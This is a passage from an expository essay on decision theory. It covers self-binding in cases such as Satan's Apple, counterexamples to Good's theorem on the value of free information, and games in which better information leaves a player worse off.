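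This reply removes most of the case for binding. An indifferent driver has no reason to abandon the plan, but he also has no reason to leave with a probability of exactly 1/3 rather than any other. The reply also doesn't help a driver who can't randomise. If he expects to drive on at the other exit, leaving looks better, with an expected payoff of 2 against 1. If he expects to leave there, he must now be at the first exit, so driving on looks better, with a payoff of 4 against 0. Neither plan is stable, and binding himself to drive on would at least get him to the motel.

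Piccione and Rubinstein find both ways of reasoning on the road appealing but neither universally valid. They have no doubt that the driver ought to carry out the plan that was best in the bar. They also mention the more radical response of no longer maximising expected utility in such cases. Savage's states of the world are outside the agent's control, but whether this driver is at the second exit depends partly on what he did at the first.

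### The cost of thinking

The standard argument also assumes that comparing options doesn't reduce the agent's utility. Suppose a promoter sends the agent an offer every day. Assessing an offer reduces utility by 0.05, and only one offer in a hundred is worth accepting, which adds 2.24. The average offer adds 0.0224 before the agent subtracts the 0.05, so the agent loses an average of about 0.03 per offer it assesses.

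This does not yet give the agent a reason to pay the promoter to stop. If it can throw the offers away unopened, it should do that and keep its money. Commitment is worthwhile only if merely having the unwanted option makes the agent worse off, for example because it has to open each letter to find out whether it is an offer. The argument about menus assumed that adding an option does no such harm.

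Organisations have a related reason to restrict themselves. Piccione and Rubinstein describe the mathematician John Isbell's interpretation of the forgetful decision maker as an organisation with many members who share its aims. The organisation may have to keep its instructions simple, or its members may be unable to tell one another what they know. A firm might tell its staff never to invest because explaining when to invest would cost more than the good investments would earn.

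### Satan's Apple

Forgetting, drugs and the time and effort of thinking all involve some limitation in the agent. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes agents with no such limitations who would still gain by binding themselves. They all face an infinite number of choices.

In the simplest case, "Trumped", Donald Trump is in Purgatory, and God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends one in Hell. He accepts. At the end of that day, God offers him two more days in Heaven for one more day in Hell. He accepts this and every later offer, so he never leaves Hell. Arntzenius and colleagues think he makes an ordinary mistake, because he judges each deal without asking which later deals he will accept.

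They devised "Satan's Apple" to remove that mistake. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, speeding up so that he finishes in a finite time. In Meacham's version, the first piece is half the apple and is worth 1/2 to Eve, the second is worth 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. She knows all this in advance and believes that taking or refusing one piece won't affect her choices about the others.

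If Eve is going to take only finitely many of the other pieces, she can add the first one without being expelled and gain 1/2. If she is going to take infinitely many of the others, she will be expelled anyway, and taking the first piece still gains her 1/2. So she takes it. The same reasoning applies to every later piece, so she ends up with the whole apple, worth 1, but is expelled from Eden. Her total is −9, and she would have had 0 if she had refused every piece.

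If Eve could bind herself at the start to take only the first ten pieces, her utility would be about 0.999. She should therefore give up almost 10 units for the ability to bind herself. Her utilities never change, she forgets nothing, and she correctly predicts every choice she will make.

The standard argument fails here because Eve has no best plan. The first n pieces are worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so taking one more is always better, and the totals approach 1. But taking all of them gives −9. Making every possible improvement leads to the best plan in a finite problem, but it leads Eve to one of the worst. In *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014) call this a discontinuity at infinity, since the utility of taking every piece is far below the limit of the utilities of taking the first n.

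Arntzenius and colleagues also give an example that uses only bets, without the large penalty that may make Eve's case look contrived. Ivan will toss a coin until it lands tails, and he offers Bill Gates an endless series of bets on when that will happen. On the first bet, Bill wins $3 if tails comes on the first toss and loses $1 if it never comes. On the second, he loses $4 if tails comes on the first toss and wins $9 if it comes on the second. On the third, he loses $10 if tails comes on the second toss and wins $21 if it comes on the third. Each bet has a positive expected value, and the first three are worth $1.50, 25 cents and 12.5 cents. But whichever toss lands tails, Bill loses $1 more on the next bet than he wins on the bet for that toss. If he takes all the bets he is certain to lose $1, whereas taking only the first is worth $1.50 on average.

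The case depends on Eve believing that her choices don't influence one another. If she thought that taking the first piece would lead her to take all the rest, and that refusing it would lead her to refuse the rest, she ought to refuse it. An ordinary resolution to stop after a million pieces wouldn't help, because the next piece would still look worth taking. The binding also has to be extremely strong. Arntzenius and colleagues credit the philosopher Jamie Dreier with observing that if Eve had even a one in ten million chance of slipping at each piece, independent of the others, she would be practically certain to slip infinitely often.

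### Is decision theory to blame?

Both sides of the dispute over Satan's Apple agree that Eve would gain by binding herself, but they disagree about whether her expulsion counts against the theory that led to it.

Arntzenius and colleagues say that Eve has done nothing irrational, because each of her choices is rational. They consider adding a rule that would condemn her whole series of choices, but reject it because people only ever face particular decisions at particular times, and the rule would give them no motive in any of those decisions. They compare Eve to an infinite team of advisers in separate cubicles, each responsible for one piece. Adviser 37 can't affect what the others recommend, so he should recommend taking piece 37. Each adviser gives Eve good advice, but following all of it gets her expelled.

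On this view, a rational agent should welcome the power to bind itself. Lacking that power is bad luck, not irrationality, but having it and failing to use it can be irrational. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine Fred, who will win a prize if he says "1" infinitely often in an endless series of turns. No single turn makes any difference, so he is indifferent each time, and he says "0" throughout. If he could have made success more likely by forming an intention at the start, he was irrational not to do so, but he did nothing wrong if he lacked that ability.

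Meacham generalizes this defence into what he calls the Binding Principle. Under this principle, a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if the result arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. Here "binding" means having extra acts available, since willpower alone would not save Eve.

Meacham rejects the principle. If Eve could bind herself, she would face a different decision problem, with different options, and doing well in that problem doesn't justify the theory's advice in the original one. Some philosophers have defended causal decision theory in a similar way, arguing that certain awkward results would disappear if the agent could choose by tossing a coin. Meacham answers that the ability to randomise is useful, as omniscience is, but we still want to know what an agent with neither should do.

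He does accept a weaker claim, that if every possible decision rule led unbound agents to disaster, it would be unfair to blame any particular rule for that. But some rules keep Eve in Eden. One is his "cohesive decision theory", which requires an agent to act as it would have bound itself to act at the outset. It ranks complete strategies using the agent's initial credences and utilities, then prescribes the action that the best strategy specifies for the present situation. When no strategy is best, it allows any that comes close enough. So it permits Eve to stop after a large finite number of pieces, even though she cannot bind herself.

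Acting on one's initial credences after learning something new may seem odd, but Meacham replies that the agent does use what it learns, because each strategy specifies what to do given each possible piece of evidence. He admits that the theory has other drawbacks. Under it, the alcoholic goes to the bar because going and not drinking was the best strategy, even though she expects to drink once she gets there. This is a serious weakness in a rule for agents who can't rely on themselves to follow through, but it doesn't arise for Eve, who always follows her rule.

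Andreou discusses another option, resoluteness, which means keeping to a plan even when it conflicts with one's present preferences. If a rational agent can be resolute, paying to remove options may be a needlessly roundabout way to get the same benefit, and only irrationally irresolute people would need to bind themselves. Standard decision theory rules out resoluteness because it requires the agent at each point to take the act that is best by its current beliefs and preferences. Eve is expelled because she follows this rule, so anyone who accepts resoluteness as rational has already rejected the rule that leads to her expulsion.

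In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz has some sympathy for the idea that an ideally rational agent would need a capacity to bind itself. He attributes this idea to Arntzenius and colleagues, although they deny that lacking the capacity is a deficiency in rationality. In his view, an agent that binds itself turns its later self into an automaton, which carries out the plan without deciding anything. If Eve binds herself to stop after ten pieces, she makes her only decision at the start, when stopping at ten is better than taking them all, and she never decides to refuse the eleventh.

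## When would an agent acting alone refuse free information?

Good's proof assumes that information is free, and an agent acting alone sometimes has reason to refuse information because this assumption fails. To check whether it does, suppose the agent looks and then does exactly what it would have done without looking. If this leaves it worse off than never having looked, the information was not free. Otherwise, the information was free, and any harm must come from what the agent chooses after looking.

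### The spoiled ending

Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld imagine someone taking a taxi to a mystery play. The driver threatens to reveal the ending, and the passenger would pay him to keep quiet.

Good compared choosing before learning with choosing afterwards, but the passenger has no decision left that the ending could affect. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives a version that includes such a decision. A reader is choosing between a crime novel and a biography, and she can first read a plot summary that names the villain. Suppose the novel is worth 10 to her with its suspense intact and 4 without it, and the biography is worth 6. If she chooses now, she reads the novel and gets 10. If she reads the summary first, she switches to the biography and gets 6, so she should be willing to give up as much as 4 to avoid the summary.

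Her utilities are fixed, since she always prefers the suspenseful novel to the biography and the biography to the spoiled novel. But the summary fails the check, because if she read it and then read the novel anyway, she would get 4 instead of 10. Good's proof assumes that the utility of an act depends only on the act and the state of the world, and here it also depends on what the agent knows. People who dread a diagnosis are in the same position if the knowledge itself makes them miserable.

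The post's second diagnosis is that the things the reader might learn do not form a partition, and that in realistic cases such possibilities never do. A reader who learns that the butler did it also learns that she knows this. The butler's guilt does not itself spoil the book, because her enjoyment depends on not knowing who the villain is. A full description of anything she might learn therefore has to include her knowing it. Every such description implies that she knows the ending, so together they leave out the case in which she never finds out.

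This second diagnosis is too broad. Anyone who reads a weather forecast also learns that they have read it, but this does them no harm because nothing they care about depends on it. The novel is different because knowing the plot changes the payoff from reading it. A comment under the post suggests treating the suspenseful reading and the spoiled reading as two different acts. That description is reasonable, but reading the summary then makes the better act unavailable, so the information still isn't free.

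### Looking that changes the state

Looking can also affect the outcome the agent cares about. In a toy case of Seidenfeld's, the favourable state has probability 0.75 if the agent does not observe a certain variable and 0.60 if it does, whatever value it sees. If an act yields utility 1 in the favourable state and 0 otherwise, observing the variable lowers the act's expected utility from 0.75 to 0.60.

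Suppose a cook's soufflé will rise with probability 0.75 if he leaves the oven door shut, but only 0.60 if he opens it to look, because opening it lets out heat. Serving a risen soufflé is worth 10 to him, a collapsed one −10, and a cake from the shop 0. If he leaves the door shut and serves the soufflé, his expected utility is 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5. If he opens the door, learns nothing useful and serves it anyway, his expected utility is 2. Looking lowers his expected utility by 3, even though he pays no fee to look.

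Now suppose that one look would tell him for certain whether the soufflé will rise. He would serve it only if it will, for an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 = 6, so he should open the door after all. The lost heat still lowers his expected utility by 3, but the information raises it by 4. Good's theorem applies to the effect of the information. Once the door is open, looking inside can't lower the cook's expected utility, and if he kept his eyes shut he would still lose the 3 from the heat.

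Good's argument assumes that looking has no effect on the state, and an agent may refuse free information when that premise fails. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* cites earlier work by Adams and Rosenkrantz and by Maher showing that the argument breaks down in both causal and evidential decision theory when acts and states are not independent. The two theories can disagree about when this happens. Suppose most homeowners who inspect their roofs have already noticed damp. Inspecting is then a sign of a leak but doesn't cause one, so a causal decision theorist would not count the leak against inspecting, while an evidential decision theorist might.

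### The unmarked clock

Ahmed and Salow describe a case that passes the check, using a clock that the philosopher Timothy Williamson devised for another purpose. The clock has no markings and a single hand, which can point in any of sixty evenly spaced directions that we can number from 0 to 59. At a glance, the agent can reliably place the hand only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, the agent learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54.

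Before looking, the agent can buy either of two bets for 60 cents. ODD pays $1 if the hand is on an odd number, and EVEN pays $1 if it is on an even number. The agent has a credence of 1/2 in each possibility, so it expects to lose 10 cents on either bet and buys neither.

Suppose it glances at the clock first, and the hand is at 53. Three positions remain possible, all equally likely, and two of them are even. The agent's credence in "even" is now 2/3, so EVEN looks worth about 67 cents. It buys EVEN for 60 cents and loses, because 53 is odd. The same thing happens wherever the hand is, because the true position is always the middle one of the three, and both its neighbours have the opposite parity. The agent can work this out in advance. It expects to lose 60 cents if it looks and nothing if it doesn't, so it should pay up to 60 cents not to look.

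The information is free, because the agent could look, still buy neither bet, and lose nothing. Good's proof does not apply here because the evidence is not partitional. The agent learns "51, 52 or 53" when the hand is at 52 and "52, 53 or 54" when it is at 53, but both statements are true if the hand is at 52. The agent has a credence of 3/60 in each of the sixty statements it might learn, so these credences add up to 3. Good's proof weights each possible result by its credence, which makes sense only if the credences add up to 1.

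The proof also assumes that a statement's being true is equivalent to the agent's learning exactly that statement. In the clock example, the probability that the hand is on an even number is 2/3 given that it is at 52, 53 or 54. But the probability is 0 given that a glance would reveal exactly "52, 53 or 54", because the hand must then be at 53.

Skyrms's extension of the theorem doesn't cover this case, because it applies only to changes in belief that the agent would endorse beforehand. An agent told that it was about to become 2/3 confident of "even" would conclude that the hand was on an odd number. Ahmed and Salow think that such conditions make the theorem too narrow, because they exclude an ordinary glance at a clock. Other writers have found that conditions weaker than partitional evidence are enough for the theorem, but the clock case doesn't meet those either.

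### Can the agent see through the clock?

If the agent knew that its evidence was exactly "52, 53 or 54", it could infer that the hand was at 53, buy ODD and win 40 cents. The example therefore requires the agent to have evidence without knowing what that evidence is. Many people will deny that this is possible. A glance at the clock produces some visual impression, and the agent could ask which position would produce it. The sixty possible impressions would form a partition, and an agent that conditionalised on its impression would benefit from looking. On this description, an agent that buys the wrong bet has good evidence but misuses it.

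Ahmed and Salow do not claim to settle this. They note that Cohen and Comesaña, building on work by Robert Stalnaker, have a formal treatment of evidence that would make the clock consistent with Good's theorem, and that Williamson and others have criticised it. They claim only that people are wrong to treat "look before you leap, if looking is free" as obvious if it depends on an unsettled theory of inexact perception.

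Another objection grants that the agent has this evidence but asks how it could act on evidence it doesn't know it has. Ahmed and Salow answer that an agent can act on a belief without first inspecting it. Their example is a dog described by the Greek philosopher Chrysippus. While chasing its prey, the dog reaches a place where three paths meet, smells nothing on two of them, and sets off down the third. We would call this rational, given what the dog believes, even though the dog doesn't know that it has beliefs.

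In the original example, the agent would avoid the problem if it knew its own preferences, because it could notice its wish to buy EVEN and conclude that the hand was on an odd number. Ahmed and Salow offer a variant in which this knowledge doesn't help. When the hand is on an odd number, the agent sees it for slightly longer and so learns its exact position, but can't tell that it has had the extra time. The agent is then certain that the number is odd. When the hand is on an even number, the agent becomes 2/3 confident that the number is odd. It buys ODD in both cases and knows beforehand that it will, so it learns nothing from its wish to buy ODD. It wins 40 cents half the time and loses 60 cents half the time, for an average loss of 10 cents, so it should still prefer not to look.

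The remaining objection is that a glance might leave the agent with a credence of, say, 0.8 in the middle position, 52, and 0.1 in each neighbour, in which case it would buy the right bet. Ahmed and Salow reply that the example needs only a credence above 0.25 in each neighbour. The agent then has a credence above 1/2 in the wrong parity, and the bets can be repriced so that it still buys the losing one. If its credences are 0.4 in the middle position and 0.3 in each neighbour, for example, it will pay 55 cents for a losing bet that it values at 60. An agent could have good reason for such an even spread if, in repeated trials, it had guessed the exact position only one time in three and had never been more than one place out.

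This reply shows that the example doesn't depend on one convenient set of credences. It doesn't show that human eyesight works this way, but Ahmed and Salow say they don't need to show that, since their argument requires only that somebody's eyesight could work this way.

### Making the act depend on the answer

Ahmed and Salow propose a substitute for Good's theorem called Conditionality. It requires a rational agent to make its act depend on the true answer to any question whenever it can do so freely.

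Suppose the agent is going to bet on heads or tails, and the question is whether it will rain tomorrow. There are four ways to make the bet depend on the answer:

| Conditional act | If it rains | If it does not rain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | Heads |
| 2 | Heads | Tails |
| 3 | Tails | Heads |
| 4 | Tails | Tails |

Acts 1 and 4 ignore the rain, so the best of the four acts can't be worse than the better of the two original bets, as with Savage's plans for the venture. The argument requires only that the agent's preferences can be represented by numbers. It doesn't depend on how the agent learns the answer, or even on whether it does, since the agent could program a computer to detect what the coin is made of and place the bet accordingly.

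Good's theorem follows from Conditionality if we add two assumptions. First, every observation gives the complete answer to some question that the agent could have specified beforehand. Second, an agent that learns the answer and then chooses will do as well as if it had picked the best conditional act at the start. The clock violates the first assumption. After a glance, the agent's bet depends on the hand's position, but the agent always makes the losing bet, buying EVEN when the hand is on an odd number and ODD when it is on an even number. A machine that could read the clock and follow the agent's instructions would do the reverse and win 40 cents every time.

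Conditionality is hard to dispute, but it is much less useful than the theorem it replaces, because an agent rarely has a machine that will carry out a conditional act. Usually the agent has to look for itself and rely on its later self to use the information well, so it still needs to know when its later self will do as well as the machine.

### Doubts about one's own updating

Good's proof requires the agent to be certain that it will conditionalise. Neth argues that a rational agent will often have some doubt about this, even when its possible evidence forms a partition. An agent may lack this certainty even if it has always conditionalised and always will.

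In Neth's simplest example, someone will toss a fair coin twice, and Ann can bet on the second toss. A correct bet wins $1 and an incorrect one loses $2, so either bet is worth −50 cents and she would rather not bet. She can see the first toss before deciding. It has no bearing on the second, but Ann has a small credence, ε, that she will commit the gambler's fallacy. If she does, she will be 0.9 confident of tails after seeing heads, and 0.9 confident of heads after seeing tails. Either way, she will bet, because the bet will seem to be worth 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = 70 cents. By her present credences that bet is worth −50 cents, so the value of seeing the first toss is −ε/2 dollars. If ε is 0.1, she should pay up to 5 cents not to see it.

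Ann gains nothing from the first toss even if she reasons perfectly, so Neth adds a case in which the information is relevant. The coin now has an unknown bias. Ann gives heads and tails equal credence at first, but if the first toss is heads, her credence in heads on the second should rise to 2/3. She can decline to bet, make a modest bet that wins or loses $1, or make a reckless bet that wins $2 or loses $10. Her danger is overreacting to the first toss. Neth supposes that she might become 0.9 confident of a repeat, but at that level the modest and reckless bets are tied at 80 cents, so the example works better with a slightly larger overreaction, such as 0.95:

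| Bet that the second toss will match the first | Value at a credence of 1/2 | Value at 2/3 | Value at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Modest bet | 0 | +0.33 | +0.90 |
| Reckless bet | −4 | −2 | +1.40 |

If Ann doesn't look, she can do no better than 0. If she looks and conditionalises, she makes the modest bet, which is worth 1/3. If she looks and overreacts, she makes the reckless bet, which is worth −2 at her present conditional credence of 2/3. If ε is her chance of overreacting, the value of looking is (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, which is negative when ε is above 1/7. With a 10 per cent chance of overreacting, the information is worth 10 cents and she should look. With a 20 per cent chance, she should pay up to about 13 cents to avoid it.

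The information passes the check, since Ann would lose nothing if she saw the first toss and then did what she would have done anyway. Seeing it doesn't change her menu or her utilities. Neth gives blind marking as an everyday example. A teacher may believe that a student's last grade is weak evidence about the present essay, and still prefer not to know whose essay it is, in case she gives that grade too much weight.

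Neth argues that even if rationality requires Ann to conditionalise, she need not be certain that she will, because what an agent should do differs from what it should expect itself to do. A runner can sensibly plan to finish a ten-kilometre race while doubting that she will. Whether Ann will conditionalise is an empirical question, and a stroke or a drug could prevent it. If she gave failure zero credence, conditionalising could never lead her to doubt herself, even on learning that she had just taken a drug that causes the gambler's fallacy.

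Neth also proves that any doubt of this kind, however slight, makes some free information harmful. Suppose the agent's credence in some proposition ought to become 0.67 but might become 0.70. The proof constructs a bet that breaks even between the two, such as one that wins 1 if the proposition is true and loses 2.2 if it is false, which breaks even at a credence of about 0.69. The agent will take the bet only if it makes the mistake, so looking can only do harm. The proof assumes that the agent's mistakes are unrelated to which act is best. Under that assumption, doubts about updating can lower the value of information but never raise it. If Ann's odd hunches about the second toss were usually right, however, she would have reason to welcome them.

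The theorem guarantees only that some harmful menu exists, and on many menus a little doubt does not change whether the agent should accept the information. In the venture, the 80 per cent test is worth 2.24 to an agent that uses it properly. Always investing after an unfavourable result would reduce the test's value by 3.04. If the agent has credence ε that it will make this mistake, the test is worth 2.24 − 3.04ε, so the agent should refuse it only if ε is more than about 0.74.

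### A ticket that any number makes worthless

The last exception can arise even when the agent observes accurately and doesn't doubt itself, but it requires infinitely many possible results. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld describe a case in which exactly one of A and B is true and the two are equally likely now, yet any integer the agent might observe would make it certain of A.

In one such case, if A is true, the integer is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. If B is true, all positive integers are equally likely. Each must then have probability 0, because infinitely many equal positive probabilities would add up to more than 1. Countable additivity rules this out, because the probabilities would add up to 0 even though one of the integers is certain to come up. An agent can accept it if its credences are only finitely additive, meaning that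 they need to add up only over finitely many mutually exclusive possibilities.

Suppose this agent observes a 3. Its prior credence in "A and 3" was 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/16, and its prior credence in "B and 3" was 0, so it becomes certain of A. The same happens with every other integer, so the agent already knows that looking will make it certain of A, although its credence in A is now only 1/2.

Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld give the agent a ticket that pays $1 if B is true and costs it $1 if A is true. The ticket is worth $0 now and will seem worth −$1 after any observation. This change alone does the agent no harm, because it has no choice to make and will win or lose the same amount whether or not it looks.

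If we let the agent pay 90 cents to get rid of the ticket, looking becomes harmful. Without looking, the agent keeps the ticket, which has an expected value of 0. After seeing any integer, the agent is certain that keeping the ticket will cost it $1, so it pays the 90 cents. Looking therefore guarantees a loss of 90 cents, and the agent should pay up to that amount to avoid it. The information is still free, because an agent that looked and kept the ticket anyway would be no worse off than one that never looked.

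Good's proof fails in this case because it requires the agent's credence in each condition to equal the sum, over all possible results, of its credence in that condition and result together. The agent's credence in B is 1/2, but its credence in "B and n" is 0 for every integer n, so the sum is 0.

The case resembles Satan's Apple. The agent could plan to pay to get rid of the ticket only if the integer is no higher than some limit. With a limit of 1, the plan is worth 2.5 cents, and each higher limit makes it worth slightly more, approaching 5 cents. But a plan to pay for every integer is worth −90 cents. As with Eve, no limit is best, and making every improvement that looks worthwhile leads to the 90-cent loss. If the agent could bind itself to pay only for integers up to 20, it would gain almost 5 cents by looking.

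In a finite version, the agent gains by looking. Suppose that if B is true, the integer is equally likely to be anything from 1 to a million. A low number is then strong evidence for A, and a high number is strong evidence for B. The agent pays to get rid of the ticket if the number is 15 or less and otherwise keeps it, and looking is worth about 5 cents. Raising the upper limit to a trillion changes almost nothing. Looking does harm only when there is no upper limit, because then no number is high enough to be evidence for B.

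This might be a reason to require countable additivity, but Savage's axioms do not imply it, and the statistician Bruno de Finetti rejected it, partly because it rules out a fair lottery over all the integers. In a passage that Neth quotes, Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld say that the only theory they know of that never requires or permits an agent to pay to avoid free data is Bayesian decision theory with a single countably additive prior. But Ann has such a prior and should still sometimes pay, so ruling out such payments also requires assuming that the agent is certain how it will update.

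### Is there always a hidden cost?

In the crime novel and soufflé examples, looking has a hidden cost, and we can easily find it with the check. In the clock, coin and ticket examples, the only possible cost is the risk that the agent will choose badly after looking. A defender of Good's theorem might count that risk, so that looking has a hidden cost whenever an agent is right to refuse it. But then "free" information would mean information that won't lead the agent to a worse choice, and the theorem would amount to the claim that harmless information does no harm. Good's own definition is more useful because we can apply it before we know whether looking would help.

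A better reply for the defender is that these three agents are not fully rational. This is plausible for the agent with the ticket, whose trouble disappears in every finite version of its problem. The clock case is harder to judge, because whether its agent has made a mistake depends on whether an agent can always tell what its evidence is. The reply is weak in Ann's case. She maximises expected utility, nothing is wrong with her credences, and she may never commit the fallacy she fears. An agent with no doubts about its future reasoning would have no reason to refuse the information, but people who know about strokes, drugs and common fallacies have good reason to doubt theirs.

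Even so, an agent can often do better than refuse to look. Ann could ask a reliable friend to watch the first toss and make the modest bet on whichever side came up. This is worth 1/3 to her however likely she is to overreact, because the friend places the bet. She should pay to stay ignorant only if she can't make this kind of arrangement and thinks her chance of overreacting is greater than one in seven.

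## Why can better information leave a player in a game worse off?

The agent's test did not affect business conditions in the venture, but other players in a game may act differently once they know she has gained information. That change can hurt her more than the information helps.

In a game, each player's payoff depends on the others' choices as well as her own. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only her own. Game theorists use Bayesian games to model situations in which players have different information (Rubinstein 2005, *Lecture G03*). In a Bayesian game, each player has credences about whatever she doesn't know, and her strategy specifies what she will do after each thing she might learn.

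### Osborne's example

Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* discusses an example from Martin Osborne's game theory textbook. Rose chooses a row (T or B) and Colin chooses a column (L, M or R). There are two equally likely states of the world. Each cell lists Rose's payoff first and Colin's second, and ε is between 0 and 1/2.

| State and row | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, T | 1, 2ε | 1, 0 | 1, 3ε |
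| State 1, B | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
| State 2, T | 1, 2ε | 1, 3ε | 1, 0 |
| State 2, B | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

Suppose neither player knows the state. If Rose plays B, Colin gets 2 from L, while M and R each give him an even chance of 3 or 0, for an average of 1.5. If she plays T, he gets 2ε from L and an average of 1.5ε from M or R. L is therefore his best choice whatever she does. Rose can work this out, so she plays B, which gives her 2, instead of T, which gives her 1. B and L form the only equilibrium, and each player gets 2.

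Now suppose Colin will learn the state before he chooses, and Rose knows this but won't learn the state herself. Whatever she does, his best choice is R in state 1 and M in state 2. Rose knows he won't play L, so B would give her 0. She plays T and gets 1, and Colin gets 3ε, which is less than 1.5. If ε is 0.1, he gets 0.3 instead of 2, so he should have been willing to pay up to 1.7 to stay ignorant. Rose loses as well, so she would have paid up to 1 to keep him ignorant.

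### Secret and known information

If Colin learned the state secretly, Rose would still play B and he would get 3. She could also make the opposite mistake, and play T because she wrongly believed that he knew the state. Colin's payoffs in the four cases are:

| | Rose thinks he doesn't know, and plays B | Rose thinks he knows, and plays T |
|---|---|---|
| Colin doesn't know the state | 2 | 2ε |
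| Colin knows the state | 3 | 3ε |

Whatever Rose believes, Colin does better if he knows the state. He loses only because her belief about him changes.

Two discoveries, taken in turn, explain the change from 2 each to the worse result. When Colin secretly learns the state, his payoff rises from 2 to 3 and Rose's falls from 2 to 0. When Rose then finds out that he knows, she switches to T, which raises her payoff from 0 to 1 and cuts his to 3ε. Each discovery helps the person who makes it, as Good's theorem would suggest, but together they leave both players worse off than at the start.

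Bassan, Gossner and Zamir (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know!'*, give examples in which information helps everyone, only the player who receives it, only the player who doesn't, or nobody. They conclude that the players' knowledge of each other's knowledge is what matters in such games.

Rose doesn't need to be certain that Colin is ignorant. If her credence that he knows the state is p, B is worth 2(1 − p) to her, which is more than 1 when p is below 1/2. But if Colin can look without being caught, Rose will expect him to, since looking helps him whatever she does, and she will play T. He needs to show her that he hasn't looked and can't look later, for example by burning the report in front of her.

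The hidden fact can also be another player's move. Suppose two firms sell the same product, the price is 12 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. If they choose their outputs without seeing each other's, each produces 4 and earns 16. If the second firm will see the first firm's output before choosing its own, the first produces 6, because it knows the second will then do best by producing 3. The first firm earns 18 and the second only 9. The second firm can't recover its 16 by ignoring what it sees, since producing 4 anyway would push the price down to 2 and earn it 8.

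*Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) points out that information can hurt a player even when the game has only one equilibrium without it and one with it, as in both of these examples. The loss in such games can't be an artifact of comparing a good equilibrium without the information to a bad one with it, as it could be in games with several equilibria.

### Being seen not to look

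In *Strategic Ignorance and Information Design*, Taneva and Wiseman (2025) study players who can refuse information. They assume that the other players observe the refusal and that nobody can reverse it. Without both conditions, getting the information would always be at least as good as refusing it, as it is for a single agent.

In their main example, a government agency is buying internet connectivity but doesn't know which of two solutions it needs. It offers the two bidders, a small company and a large one, a report that would identify the right solution. If both read it, the small company invests in that solution and the large company responds with a low bid, which gives each a payoff of 1. The small company can instead submit its bid before the report comes out. It then doesn't invest, because investing without knowing the right solution isn't worthwhile, and the large company can bid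 high. Each company then gets 2, while the agency's payoff falls from 1 to 0.

An agency that expected this might change the report so that the companies would want to read it. Taneva and Wiseman prove that the power to refuse information can leave all the players worse off, even if the provider wants to help them. The provider may have to replace the most useful information with something less useful so that everyone will choose to look.

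Economist George Akerlof's used-car market has a similar problem. Suppose a good car is worth 10 to the buyer and 8 to the dealer, a bad one is worth 4 to the buyer and 2 to the dealer, and the two kinds are equally common. If neither person can tell them apart, the car is worth 7 to the buyer and 5 to the dealer on average, so they can trade at 6 and each gain 1. If the buyer knows that the dealer can tell, she won't pay 6, because he would sell only bad cars at that price. She won't pay the 8 he needs for a good car either, because he would also sell bad cars at 8, and the average car is worth only 7 to her. Only bad cars sell. If they sell for 3, the dealer gains 1 half the time, for an average of 0.5 instead of 1. Wheeler notes that dealers usually solve the problem by giving buyers more information, through certificates and warranties, but that making dealers as ignorant as buyers would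 also work.

*The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) deals with a proposer who picks a policy from a basket and a responder who may have trouble telling which policies would harm her. Suppose the basket holds two policies that she can't tell apart. Each is equally likely to be fair, worth 2 to both people, or greedy, worth 3 to the proposer and −1 to the responder. If the proposer picks blindly, the responder expects 0.5 from accepting, so she accepts and he expects 2.5. If he can see what he is choosing, he proposes a greedy policy whenever there is one, which is three times in four. She then expects −0.25 from accepting, so she refuses and both get 0.

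The proposer's preference reverses if the responder can recognise and refuse greedy policies. By looking, he can then find a fair policy three times in four, for an expected payoff of 1.5, while a blind choice gives him 1. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* proves that the proposer does better by looking if the responder's ability to tell policies apart is above a threshold, and otherwise by choosing at random or committing himself to remain uninformed. He may therefore gain by teaching her to judge the policies.

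People seem to understand at least some of the ways information can hurt a player. In *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025) paired laboratory participants and showed them two games, one of which they would play. Each participant chose whether to learn, for free, which game it was, and the experimenters told the other player about that choice before play began. Participants recognised that staying ignorant could lead the other player to cooperate more, and their tendency to refuse the information was consistent with rational behaviour.

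The experimenters made the refusal easy to notice. Outside the laboratory, players often have to guess what others know from those others' incentives to find out. In *Rationally inattentive and strategically (Un)sophisticated*, Spurlino (2026) argues from a trading-game experiment that people have a limited ability to do this. If Rose never considers whether Colin has looked, she will keep playing B, and he will have no reason to stay ignorant.

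### When information cannot hurt

Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objected to the usual way of showing that information can hurt a player, which is to compare the equilibria of two separate games. He argued that we should treat the two games as parts of one larger game, and proved that if one player's information improves and everyone else's stays the same, that player can't be worse off in equilibrium.

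Suppose we change Osborne's example so that chance decides whether Colin learns the state, and Rose can't see whether he has. If he learns it 10 per cent of the time, Rose plays B, and Colin gets 3 when he knows the state and 2 when he doesn't. If he learns it 90 per cent of the time, she plays T, and those payoffs become 3ε and 2ε. Within each version of the game, Colin does better when he learns the state. But his average payoff is 2.1 in the 10 per cent version and only 2.9ε in the 90 per cent version, so he should still turn down an offer to move openly from the first to the second. Neyman's result is consistent with Osborne's original example because Rose's information changes there too.

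Public information is also harmless to the player who receives it in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. A player's equilibrium payoff there is the most she can guarantee herself whatever her opponent does, and more information can't lower that guarantee because she can still ignore it. Osborne's game is not zero-sum, and Colin's payoff of 2 was never guaranteed. The information raises the payoff he can guarantee himself from 2ε to 3ε, but he loses the extra payoff he was getting only because B also suited Rose.

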